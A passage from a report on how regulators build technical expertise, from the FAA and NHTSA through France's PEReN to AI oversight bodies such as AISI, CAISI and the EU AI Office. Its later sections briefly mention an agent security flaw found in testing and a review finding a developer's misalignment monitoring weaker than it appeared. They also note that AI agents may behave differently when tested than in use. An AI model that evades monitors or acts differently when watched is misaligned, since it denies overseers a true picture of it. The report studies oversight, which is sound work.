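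An FAA survey of its safety staff in 2019 and 2020 suggests the discontent was wider. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. But only a quarter of the safety staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents (71%) said their immediate manager supported safety, so the distrust seems to have centred on senior leaders.

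### The defence of delegation

The FAA's main defence is that it cannot do all the checks itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would also have to compete with manufacturers to hire that many aircraft engineers. Company engineers also know the product best, as they did with MCAS, but the problem in that case was that they did not tell the FAA what they knew.

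Elwell also pointed to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that the whole system, including pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, was very safe, but weaker evidence about the newer form of delegation, because most of those flights used designs that the FAA had approved earlier. The figure also would not have included either 737 MAX crash, because both airlines were foreign.

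The record suggests that delegation works for familiar technology. The 787's batteries and MCAS were both new to Boeing's commercial aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classed them as critical to safety. A regulator that delegates most checks therefore needs its best engineers to decide what it must not delegate, and they can do that only if they learn about new features early.

### The 2020 reform law

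The House inquiry led to bipartisan legislation, as the committee's chairman noted in *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about software that can act without a pilot's command. It gives the FAA a say in who serves as a company's representatives, protects those representatives' direct contact with the agency, and restricts the delegation of certification work on new safety-critical features that the FAA has not reviewed. It also authorised extra money for the FAA to recruit and retain engineers, software experts and specialists in how pilots respond to aircraft systems.

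These rules could take effect faster than the FAA could find experienced engineers. Two months after the law passed, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "much work remains".

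In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories, but they oversee production and do not fill the gap in design engineering that the 2020 law was meant to address.

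It is unclear how far the FAA had closed that gap by 2026. The law authorised money for recruitment, but Congress still had to provide it each year, and the agency's total staff numbers do not show how many experienced engineers work on new designs. Meanwhile, in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, partly so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching production.

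### NHTSA and Toyota's electronics

Car regulation in the United States relies on manufacturers even more than aviation regulation does. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects mainly after the cars are on the road. The National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* notes that the agency does not consider it part of its mission to "prove out" vehicles. NHTSA can therefore manage with far fewer engineers than the FAA would need, except when it has to find a fault in a complicated system.

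In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars that could accelerate unintentionally, because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronic throttle, in which sensors and software replace the cable between the pedal and the engine. NHTSA had little of the expertise needed to investigate it. Congressional investigators said agency officials had told them that NHTSA employed no electrical or software engineers. Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, replied that it did have some electrical engineers, but nobody argued that it had a team that could examine Toyota's software.

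Congress asked for a study, and NHTSA asked NASA for help because its engineers test spacecraft electronics and had no stake in the car industry. NASA's team analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and studied the throttle's circuits, while other tests exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. According to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's own engineers used their Ohio laboratory to check whether the failures NASA considered could happen on the road. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) presents the results in 177 pages, with another 134 on the software.

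The department had expected this study and a broader one by the National Academies to cost a combined $3 million or so. That sum would pay for about 15 specialists for a year at $200,000 each, but NHTSA could hardly have recruited such a team and finished the work in the ten months NASA took.

### What NASA found

NASA found no evidence that faulty electronics had caused large unintended accelerations. LaHood went further, saying "The jury is back, the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause, "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

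NASA's engineers had been more careful. They had identified two sensor faults that together could in theory open the throttle, though they found no sign that this had happened on the road. They also warned that failing to find a cause did not prove the electronics were safe. NHTSA needed its own specialists to explain this distinction to the people announcing the result.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that works with lawyers who sue carmakers, also complained that NHTSA had made it "extremely difficult" for outsiders to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. The firm had an interest in keeping the question open, but NASA had studied Toyota's code under confidentiality rules, so few independent experts could repeat the analysis.

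The question came up again in 2013, when an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash. A software expert for the victims had spent well over a year examining the code. He testified that it contained serious defects and that NASA had wrongly believed a computer chip in the car had protection against memory errors. The verdict did not settle the engineering question, and NASA had considered a wider range of evidence than one crash. But by then NASA's team had gone back to other work. When a Toyota owner asked NHTSA in 2014 to investigate a different model, the agency could put NASA's report in the file but could not easily ask the engineers to test the new claims. NHTSA denied the request in 2015.

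Borrowing engineers let NHTSA complete one deep inquiry that it could not have carried out alone, but did not leave it with staff who would notice the next problem. NHTSA had also missed a defective ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags and was eventually linked to 124 deaths. General Motors had withheld information, but NHTSA conceded in 2015 that its own investigators had not properly understood how the airbags worked, which kept them from connecting crash reports they already had. An outside team cannot do this daily review of crash reports, because agencies call one in only after someone has recognised a problem.

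### What the National Academies advised

In early 2012, the National Academies committee advised that NHTSA could not realistically be expected to hire and keep specialists in every part of car electronics, because the technology was changing too fast. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts, closer involvement in setting the industry's technical standards, and a full review of whether the defects office had the people and tools for electronic vehicles. It also wanted all new cars to have recorders that would show what the driver and the car had done before a crash.

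This combination would have addressed some of the weaknesses of borrowing outside engineers for a single project, because a standing panel can follow a subject for years and recorders supply evidence without a special study. But the panel's members would have other jobs, so NHTSA would still need enough technical staff to know what to ask them. Later in 2012, Congress adopted part of this idea by creating a council within NHTSA for vehicle electronics and software and a programme to recruit engineering students.

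### Automated vehicles and the cuts of 2025

Automated driving made it more important for regulators to keep their technical knowledge current. NASA had examined electronics that stayed much the same after the cars left the factory. A company can now change its driving software over the internet every few weeks, so a ten-month study might describe a version no longer in use. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The reports gave it a steady supply of data, which it needed skilled staff to interpret.

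The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) both borrowed and hired automation experts. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, became its senior safety adviser in 2021 and left after about a year. In 2023 NHTSA set up an office for automation safety. It had about seven people by early 2025, according to press reports.

About three of them lost their jobs in February 2025, when the administration dismissed recently hired employees across the government. As at the consumer finance bureau, the technical team was especially vulnerable because it was new. Elon Musk's role in the cuts again raised a conflict of interest, because NHTSA was investigating driving software made by his car company, Tesla. There is no public evidence that he singled out the office. Many more people then left NHTSA under the government's voluntary resignation scheme, and the agency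 lost more than a quarter of its staff that year.

NHTSA continued to investigate, and in October 2025 it opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their driving software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Opening an inquiry mainly requires someone to notice a pattern in complaints and crash reports, but to decide whether a software update has fixed the problem, NHTSA will need engineers to test the new version and others to test later versions.

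## Technical teams shared by several regulators

NHTSA had NASA's engineers for only ten months. A government can instead set up a permanent technical team for several regulators to share. France did this in 2020 with the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), whose data scientists and developers help public bodies oversee online platforms. The European Commission opened a centre with a similar role in 2023. In the United States, state enforcement offices have mostly hired technologists one or two at a time.

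### France's PEReN

A national consultation in 2019 concluded that French authorities were poorly equipped to analyse the data of large platforms. The government chose to have a single team, PEReN, rather than give each regulator a few data scientists. PEReN's director, Nicolas Deffieux, told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, in May 2025 that it did so because regulators with very different laws often need the same technical solution. For example, a program that collects public web pages can serve both a privacy regulator and a consumer protection agency.

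A decree of August 2020 created PEReN and put it under the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. Deffieux had worked at the telecoms regulator for 11 years and at the competition authority for eight, so he knew two of its future clients well. The team had seven people at the end of 2020 and 16 a year later, according to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021*. By May 2025 it had about 30.

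Most of PEReN's specialists are engineers or hold doctorates. They write their own software and do not use subcontractors, so that what they learn stays within the state. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* gives no figures for salaries or staff turnover, but it describes fierce competition for such specialists. PEReN hopes that the government's common pay policy for digital jobs, issued in January 2024, will help. It is also a registered research organisation that takes on doctoral students and publishes code, which may appeal to people who would otherwise stay at a university.

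PEReN's clients include the regulators for privacy (the CNIL), broadcasting and online content (Arcom), telecoms, transport and platform work, and also the consumer protection agency and the service that tracks foreign disinformation. Its *Rapport d'activité 2022* says that every independent authority that gained the right to use the team asked to do so.

Sharing a technical team added paperwork. PEReN signs an agreement with each client that takes account of the client's legal position. In 2021 these agreements took 120 days on average, longer than the average US federal appointment. PEReN also had to delay or resize 14 of its 25 projects that year, though it abandoned none.

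### Age checks and cookie banners

PEReN's work on age checks shows how a shared team can influence a rule. In 2022 it reviewed how online services checked users' ages and found almost none that did so both reliably and privately. With the CNIL and a professor at the École Polytechnique, it then built a prototype based on "double anonymity". A bank or phone company, for example, could confirm that someone is an adult without learning which site had asked, and the site would not learn who the person was.

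PEReN and the CNIL later helped Arcom write its technical standard for age checks on pornographic sites, which requires those sites to offer at least one method with double anonymity. The prototype had already shown that such a method was technically possible. PEReN could support both regulators, although the CNIL was mainly concerned with privacy and Arcom with keeping children off the sites.

A second project began as a study of dark patterns for a group of public bodies. PEReN built a prototype that measured features such as the size and contrast of buttons. In 2023 the CNIL asked for a version that could examine cookie consent banners. It visits many French sites, imitates a visitor's choices and records how each site changes if the visitor refuses cookies. The CNIL can use it to compare sites and repeat the measurements later, which would be very slow by hand. PEReN's report does not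 say whether the results led to any penalties.

The team also ran a working group on Google's Privacy Sandbox project, which the CMA was supervising in Britain. It gave several French authorities the same technical analysis, and each made its own legal judgment. Sharing the analysis cost each authority less than embedding its own specialists, as the CMA did, but the arrangement was better suited to understanding the project than to changing it.

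### What PEReN may collect

In PEReN's first year, some platforms refused to cooperate with it, and the law left unclear whether it could automatically collect even public data. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale criticised regulators' heavy dependence on platforms' goodwill. A law of October 2021 and a decree of April 2022 then let PEReN collect publicly accessible data for experiments, and platforms cannot object. PEReN has to notify the platform, avoid disrupting the service and delete the data afterwards, and it may not use facial recognition.

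Parliament extended this power to the providers of AI systems in 2024. The French government's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025) then set rules for automated data collection in PEReN's research as well as its experiments. Before these changes, the team had already used its power to test commercial language models from the outside and concluded that existing methods were not good enough for such tests.

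PEReN is neither a regulator nor an investigator, which limits the studies it can do. In one experiment, it programmed smartphones to imitate a TikTok user interested in a particular subject, and measured how quickly the recommendations adapted. The algorithm very quickly detected both the interest and a later change of interest. Members of parliament wanted to know what the app shows to teenagers, but to find out, PEReN would need accounts with false identities that interacted with other users and probably posted videos. Deffieux said his team had the technical and statistical skills for such a study but no legal right to do it. A regulator with the necessary powers would have to take part, such as the consumer protection agency, whose investigators are allowed to use false identities.

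The team has also tried to get data as a research organisation. In April 2024 it asked TikTok for access to the company's interface for researchers, for a project on detecting hate speech. TikTok asked PEReN to show that it would not share the access with other parts of the government. PEReN sent detailed answers, but more than a year later it was still receiving new questions and had no access. TikTok's worry had some basis, since PEReN does research but, unlike a university, exists to help the authorities that enforce the law. PEReN could have taken the matter to Arcom and the Commission, but it chose to wait for the new decree.

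Other companies varied in how willingly they cooperated. Google once voluntarily let PEReN change the settings of a recommendation system and watch the effects on users. Snapchat threatened legal action if PEReN's experiment with its chatbot caused a problem. When a regulator asks for PEReN's help in a case, the regulator can use its own powers to obtain information, so access depends much less on the company's willingness to cooperate.

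### Seventy projects and 30 people

PEReN had almost 70 projects in its 2023 programme, about three times as many as in 2021. Even with 30 people, that averages about five person-months per project. By then the team had been rationing its help for two years. It weighs the work involved against the value to the client, and favours projects that need the most advanced techniques or produce tools that others can reuse. This is a sensible use of rare skills, but a regulator with an urgent but technically routine problem could lose out.

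The annual programme is also poorly suited to work that regulators can't foresee. PEReN says its method works as long as enough clients can predict their needs. A regulator can plan a study of cookie banners a year ahead, but not its response to a whistleblower or a company's sudden change of policy.

Sharing specialists should still reduce the total number a government needs. Suppose ten regulators each need one specialist in a quiet year and five in a busy year, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If each regulator hires enough of its own staff for a busy year, they need 50 people between them. A shared team of 38 would be enough about 95% of the time, because more than seven of the ten would rarely be busy at once.

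That saving depends on the regulators being busy at different times. Generative AI reached the public in 2023 and raised questions for many of them at once, while new EU laws on digital services and markets were also adding work. If all ten regulators are busy in the same year, they need 50 people whether or not they share staff.

The team's position inside government could also cause problems. Ministers approve its work programme every year, and the economy ministry pays its staff, but many of its clients are supposed to be independent of ministers. A 2024 law partly addresses this by providing that PEReN works "in complete independence" when it helps Arcom coordinate enforcement of EU rules on digital services. PEReN also had no budget line of its own, and it asked for dedicated resources in both its 2022 and 2023 reports. If the ministry cut the team, all the regulators would lose its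 help at once.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023). It supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, which already employed AI researchers in Seville. ECAT has since recruited through open calls, including one for an applied data scientist to work on enforcement and another for specialists in auditing and evaluation.

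PEReN says the Commission chose a model similar to its own for ECAT. Like PEReN, ECAT is separate from the officials who run the cases, but its enforcement work is mainly for one client, the Commission department that applies the act. The Joint Research Centre describes ECAT as contributing expertise to the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role".

The Commission has the powers that PEReN lacks. It can start with a formal request for information, then interview people, inspect a company's premises and require access to its data and algorithms. The tasks of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) include inspecting algorithmic systems, running technical tests on them and advising on how regulators and researchers can get data securely (*About ECAT*, 2026). Its specialists can help work out how a recommendation system behaves, while enforcement officials decide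 what to demand from the company and whether it has broken the law.

It is much harder to tell which decisions ECAT has influenced, and its description of its work mentions none. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, the poor state of its advertising register and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers. Specialists could test much of this from outside the company, so the case suited ECAT's skills, but ECAT's contribution is unclear.

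Tech Policy Press' *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement* discusses how few legal documents about the methods, sources and results of these investigations are public. The Commission sometimes credits others. When it opened proceedings against Snapchat, it cited information from Dutch and German regulators and input from academic researchers, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*. It could credit its own technical centre in the same way without publishing confidential data.

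There are reasons to keep some methods secret. Deffieux warned that a company could change how its algorithm behaves in the version it offers for testing, and a doctoral student at PEReN found that a platform can, in extreme cases, deceive an auditor. But secrecy also hides good work. PEReN's clients decide whether their projects are confidential, and the team rarely publishes more, although Deffieux would like to. At the hearing of the parliamentary inquiry into TikTok, the chairman said that members were learning of some of PEReN's relevant studies for the first time, and the inquiry asked for a list of all the team's work. Voters and other researchers are even less likely to know about such studies, so they have little chance of judging whether the team is worth its cost.

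### One technologist in a state office

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection and other laws in the United States. In the interview by Sherman and colleagues, Erie Meyer estimated that perhaps 20 of them have technical staff, some of whom are investigators who happen to have a technical background. She saw this as impressive growth but said that in many states one person leads all the work on consumer protection and privacy. One technical hire would be a large addition to such an office.

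In a guide that offices can copy and adapt, Nguyen and colleagues explain what technologists can do at each stage of a case, from the first suspicion to a settlement. An office without technologists could ask for help from its state's digital service team or from U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan group that helps public bodies for free. Nguyen and colleagues suggest asking the group to study how scammers use large platforms to target older people, and to build a prototype that lets the office watch for new schemes.

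One person can correct a basic misunderstanding before it shapes a case. During the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, a lawyer told Meyer that Facebook could solve the problem by not tracking people on its own website. Meyer opened the site of the lawyer's small-town newspaper and used the browser's developer tools to show a tracking pixel, code that sends another company data about each visit. A remedy limited to Facebook's own site would not have covered this kind of tracking. The lawyer did not know there was anything to ask, and so would not have thought to request this demonstration from an outside team.

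A technologist can also make a legal demand more precise. In a case about a manipulative screen design, Meyer would ask for the performance targets of the team that built it. For a chatbot that flatters its users, Meyer would look at the company's test results for different versions. These records can show what a company was trying to achieve as well as what it released. Laura Edelson, who has helped state regulators with smaller questions, spends much of that time translating technical jargon. Edelson asks lawyers to repeat what they understood, because they seldom interrupt when they are lost.

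A lone technologist, however, could hardly build and maintain a tool that checks thousands of websites while also advising on every case. The same person is unlikely to be an expert in security, interface design and machine learning, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. Offices may also misuse the post. Meyer says the first technical person in an office is sometimes asked to fix the printer. If the technologist leaves, the office may again have no technical expertise.

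### Distance from the case

A technologist who works beside the lawyers can notice a question nobody has asked. A shared team mostly gets questions that its clients already recognise as technical, and Deffieux says PEReN does best with precise ones. The OCC had the same problem at JPMorgan, where nobody seems to have asked the OCC's modelling specialists about the bank's new risk model.

Shared teams have an advantage in the work they can offer. Most of the CMA's data scientists preferred coding to casework, and PEReN can offer its specialists technical work for many clients, alongside colleagues who understand it. This should help PEReN retain staff, but without turnover figures for PEReN, ECAT or the state offices, nobody can tell which arrangement retains them best.

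Regulators can employ their own technologists and also use a shared team. The CNIL does both, turning to PEReN for tools that would take too much of its own technologists' time. Its staff know enough to define the problem and use the results, and it has the legal powers to act on them. For a small US state office, the equivalent would be one technologist who knows the cases and can call on a larger team shared by several states. The states would still have to agree on who pays for that team, whose cases come first and which of them may see the data.

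## How AI oversight bodies have hired, kept staff and gained access

Since 2023 governments have set up bodies to test or regulate the most advanced AI models, and these bodies compete with AI companies for specialists. Britain opened what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The United States announced a similar institute that month and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024. The AI Office can legally require developers to cooperate, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with them.

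### How Britain hired AI specialists

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its recruitment notice *Director AISI*. The institute put its funding at £66 million a year. That is about £330,000 per employee, so a large share must go on things other than salaries, such as research grants. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

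The people AISI wanted to hire normally start a new job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission ensures that government departments recruit through fair and open competition, but it can exempt some appointments if the civil service needs them. In 2024 it began a pilot of "class approvals" with AISI. These let AISI appoint a small number of people to specified kinds of role without open competition, as long as it interviewed them on both technical skill and behaviour and reported regularly on whom it hired. The Commission later let AISI's department make more appointments this way and extended the method to other organisations.

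But exemptions of this kind are for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing appointed for 24 months. AISI also asks applicants for ordinary technical posts to be able to stay at least 24 months. Some will stay longer, but short terms mean constant hiring, and a future government could shrink AISI by letting appointments lapse. At the US consumer finance bureau, technologists on fixed terms were among the first to lose their jobs.

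### A supplement worth half the salary

AISI pays its technical staff a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Tech Nation's job notice *Cyber Security researcher* lists total pay of £65,000 to £75,000 at one level, of which £35,720 is base salary. At the next level, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist AISI* lists a total of £85,000 to £95,000, of which £42,495 is base salary. Without the allowance, staff at that level would earn less than the CMA's more junior data engineers, who start at £49,400.

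The government did not have to rewrite its pay scale to offer the allowance. Only specialists receive it, whereas pay parity raised salaries across the SEC. Even with the allowance, senior technical staff at AISI earn well below the pay range that Gardhouse and colleagues found at AI companies' European offices.

In June 2026 AISI advertised for two equal co-leaders on very different pay. The director, who would handle policy, national security and operations, would earn £100,000 to £162,500. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice offered £230,000 to £240,000, plus an employer's pension contribution of more than £66,000, to someone with a significant body of original research in advanced AI. That salary is well above the £174,000 maximum that Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reports for the official in charge of AI across DSIT.

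The research post was also open, with special approval, to people who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting can still exclude them from some work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, so AISI can hire foreign researchers for its less sensitive work.

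### Changes at the top

AISI has changed leaders several times since mid-2025. Its director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to run AI policy for the department in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over. He wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that he had joined "only a few months ago", and AISI later listed him as interim director. By the end of November 2026, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

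AISI also lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had helped build its technical team and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair, which should help AISI keep some of her knowledge. But because she had held both jobs, the government had to look for a chief technologist and a prime ministerial adviser at the same time.

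Changes of leadership matter more at AISI than at a regulator with legal powers, because AISI's access to unreleased models partly depends on its relationships with AI companies. It advertised the research post for someone who can build relationships and trust with those companies. But familiarity with the companies also creates a revolving door problem. Leung had earlier led a governance team at OpenAI. In September 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee questioned a more direct conflict in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. The committee chair asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA.

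### Staff in Washington and Brussels

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards. It started with much less money than its British counterpart. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. At $250,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre can partly make up for this by working with other parts of government. In late 2024 it set up a task force with agencies including the defence, energy and homeland security departments, whose staff know far more about weapons and classified threats than most AI researchers do.

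The American centre also works under the federal pay ceiling, which is lower than base pay for senior technical staff at those offices. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the administration changed. The new administration kept the centre but changed its name and purpose, putting more weight on national security, industry standards and foreign models. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As with the FTC's technology office, new leaders kept a technical team they could use for their own priorities.

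The AI Office reached more than 125 employees in 2025, but that total includes lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI, so it is not comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff. Its initial budget was €46.5 million. The office hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who serve for limited terms and normally have to be EU citizens. It therefore recruits from a smaller pool than AISI, and it pays less.

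The Commission has also tried to buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help assessing risks from general-purpose models, such as misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control. Because recruitment is slow, contractors can build tests sooner than the office can fill posts. But the office still needs enough specialists to choose between bids and recognise weak tests, which makes its difficulty filling senior technical posts more serious.

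### Access by agreement

AISI was slow to gain access to models. AI companies had said at a summit in November 2023 that they would let governments test their models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. That August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Before the end of the year, the two governments' teams jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, with only limited time for each.

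Access later became deeper. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said it had given AISI unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. This let testers look for weaknesses in one layer of protection at a time, rather than spend weeks getting past all of them at once. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

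The fixes are specific enough to count as evidence that government testers changed a product, even though companies have an interest in describing such work as a success. The fixes also suggest that firms cooperate voluntarily because it saves them trouble when a government finds a flaw before criminals do. Firms have less reason to cooperate when a test suggests that they should delay a profitable model.

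In September 2026 the main threat to AISI's access came from the US government. The White House asked AI companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated reason, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "Because they’re American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

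Britain regained its access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. By early December, AISI had published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 100 specialists AISI had worked hard to recruit could not prevent the interruption. It was short, but a company could release a model within 17 days, before AISI had a chance to find problems.

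### Should Britain compel access?

In November 2026 Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their release. It also points out that a voluntary arrangement does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A right of access alone would not resolve this, because AISI could test every model and still have no power to stop a company from releasing one it considered dangerous.

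In October the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). But in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that most such models come from the United States and China, so Britain might lose access to them if it passed such a law. The two positions are compatible if the government wants the power for emergencies but does not want to test every model routinely.

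Reynolds's worry is plausible. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer some of its AI models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, knowing that large fines could follow. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies would give up less by leaving it. A legal power might also make companies less willing to share anything beyond what the law required, such as the unpublished details of safeguards that helped AISI find weaknesses.

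### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, a series of powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

1. It can require documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access to the model through a software interface or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.
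3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is itself a ground for a fine.

Companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a June 2026 amendment delayed separate rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

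The office receives some information under the code of practice without having to demand it formally. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter agreed to give the office a report on each of their most powerful models, normally by the time the model is released. The report covers the risks the company found and how it dealt with them. They also agreed to report serious incidents within set deadlines. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

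| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Agreements | Agreements | AI Act |
| What it normally gets | Models before release, some with safeguards removed | Models before and after release | Risk reports around the time of release |
| What it can demand | Nothing | Nothing | Information, then access to the model |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | Fine |

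AISI thus often sees a model before the AI Office does, although the AI Office has far more power. A report can describe tests thoroughly and still leave out the one that would have shown a problem, as Boeing's certification plans left out the redesign of MCAS. To notice such a gap, the AI Office needs people who have run these kinds of tests themselves.

It is too early to judge how well the EU's powers work. The Commission can request information without announcing it, so the first use of these powers may leave no public record. Under the Digital Services Act, it issued its first fine more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that occasional checks are poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision and may behave differently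 in use than in tests.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Some private organisations now have closer access to AI companies than these public bodies are known to have. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

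OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. If the right to redact is worded broadly, a company could use it to remove the evidence behind a criticism as well as to protect trade secrets. A delay of a few weeks may mean that a report on a model comes out after the model's release.

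The comparison with bank examiners holds for access but not for authority. A bank must admit its examiners and correct the problems they formally identify, whereas METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings. Both companies also chose their evaluators and have no legal obligation to renew the arrangements. However, METR can publish what it finds, while most of what bank examiners write is confidential.

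Unpublished evidence can change an evaluator's view. On 20 October METR released a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend). METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this is a point in favour of the arrangement, though the overall conclusion was acceptable to the company.

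Six people cannot read everything in a large company, so they rely on employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether employees will feel free to do that. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

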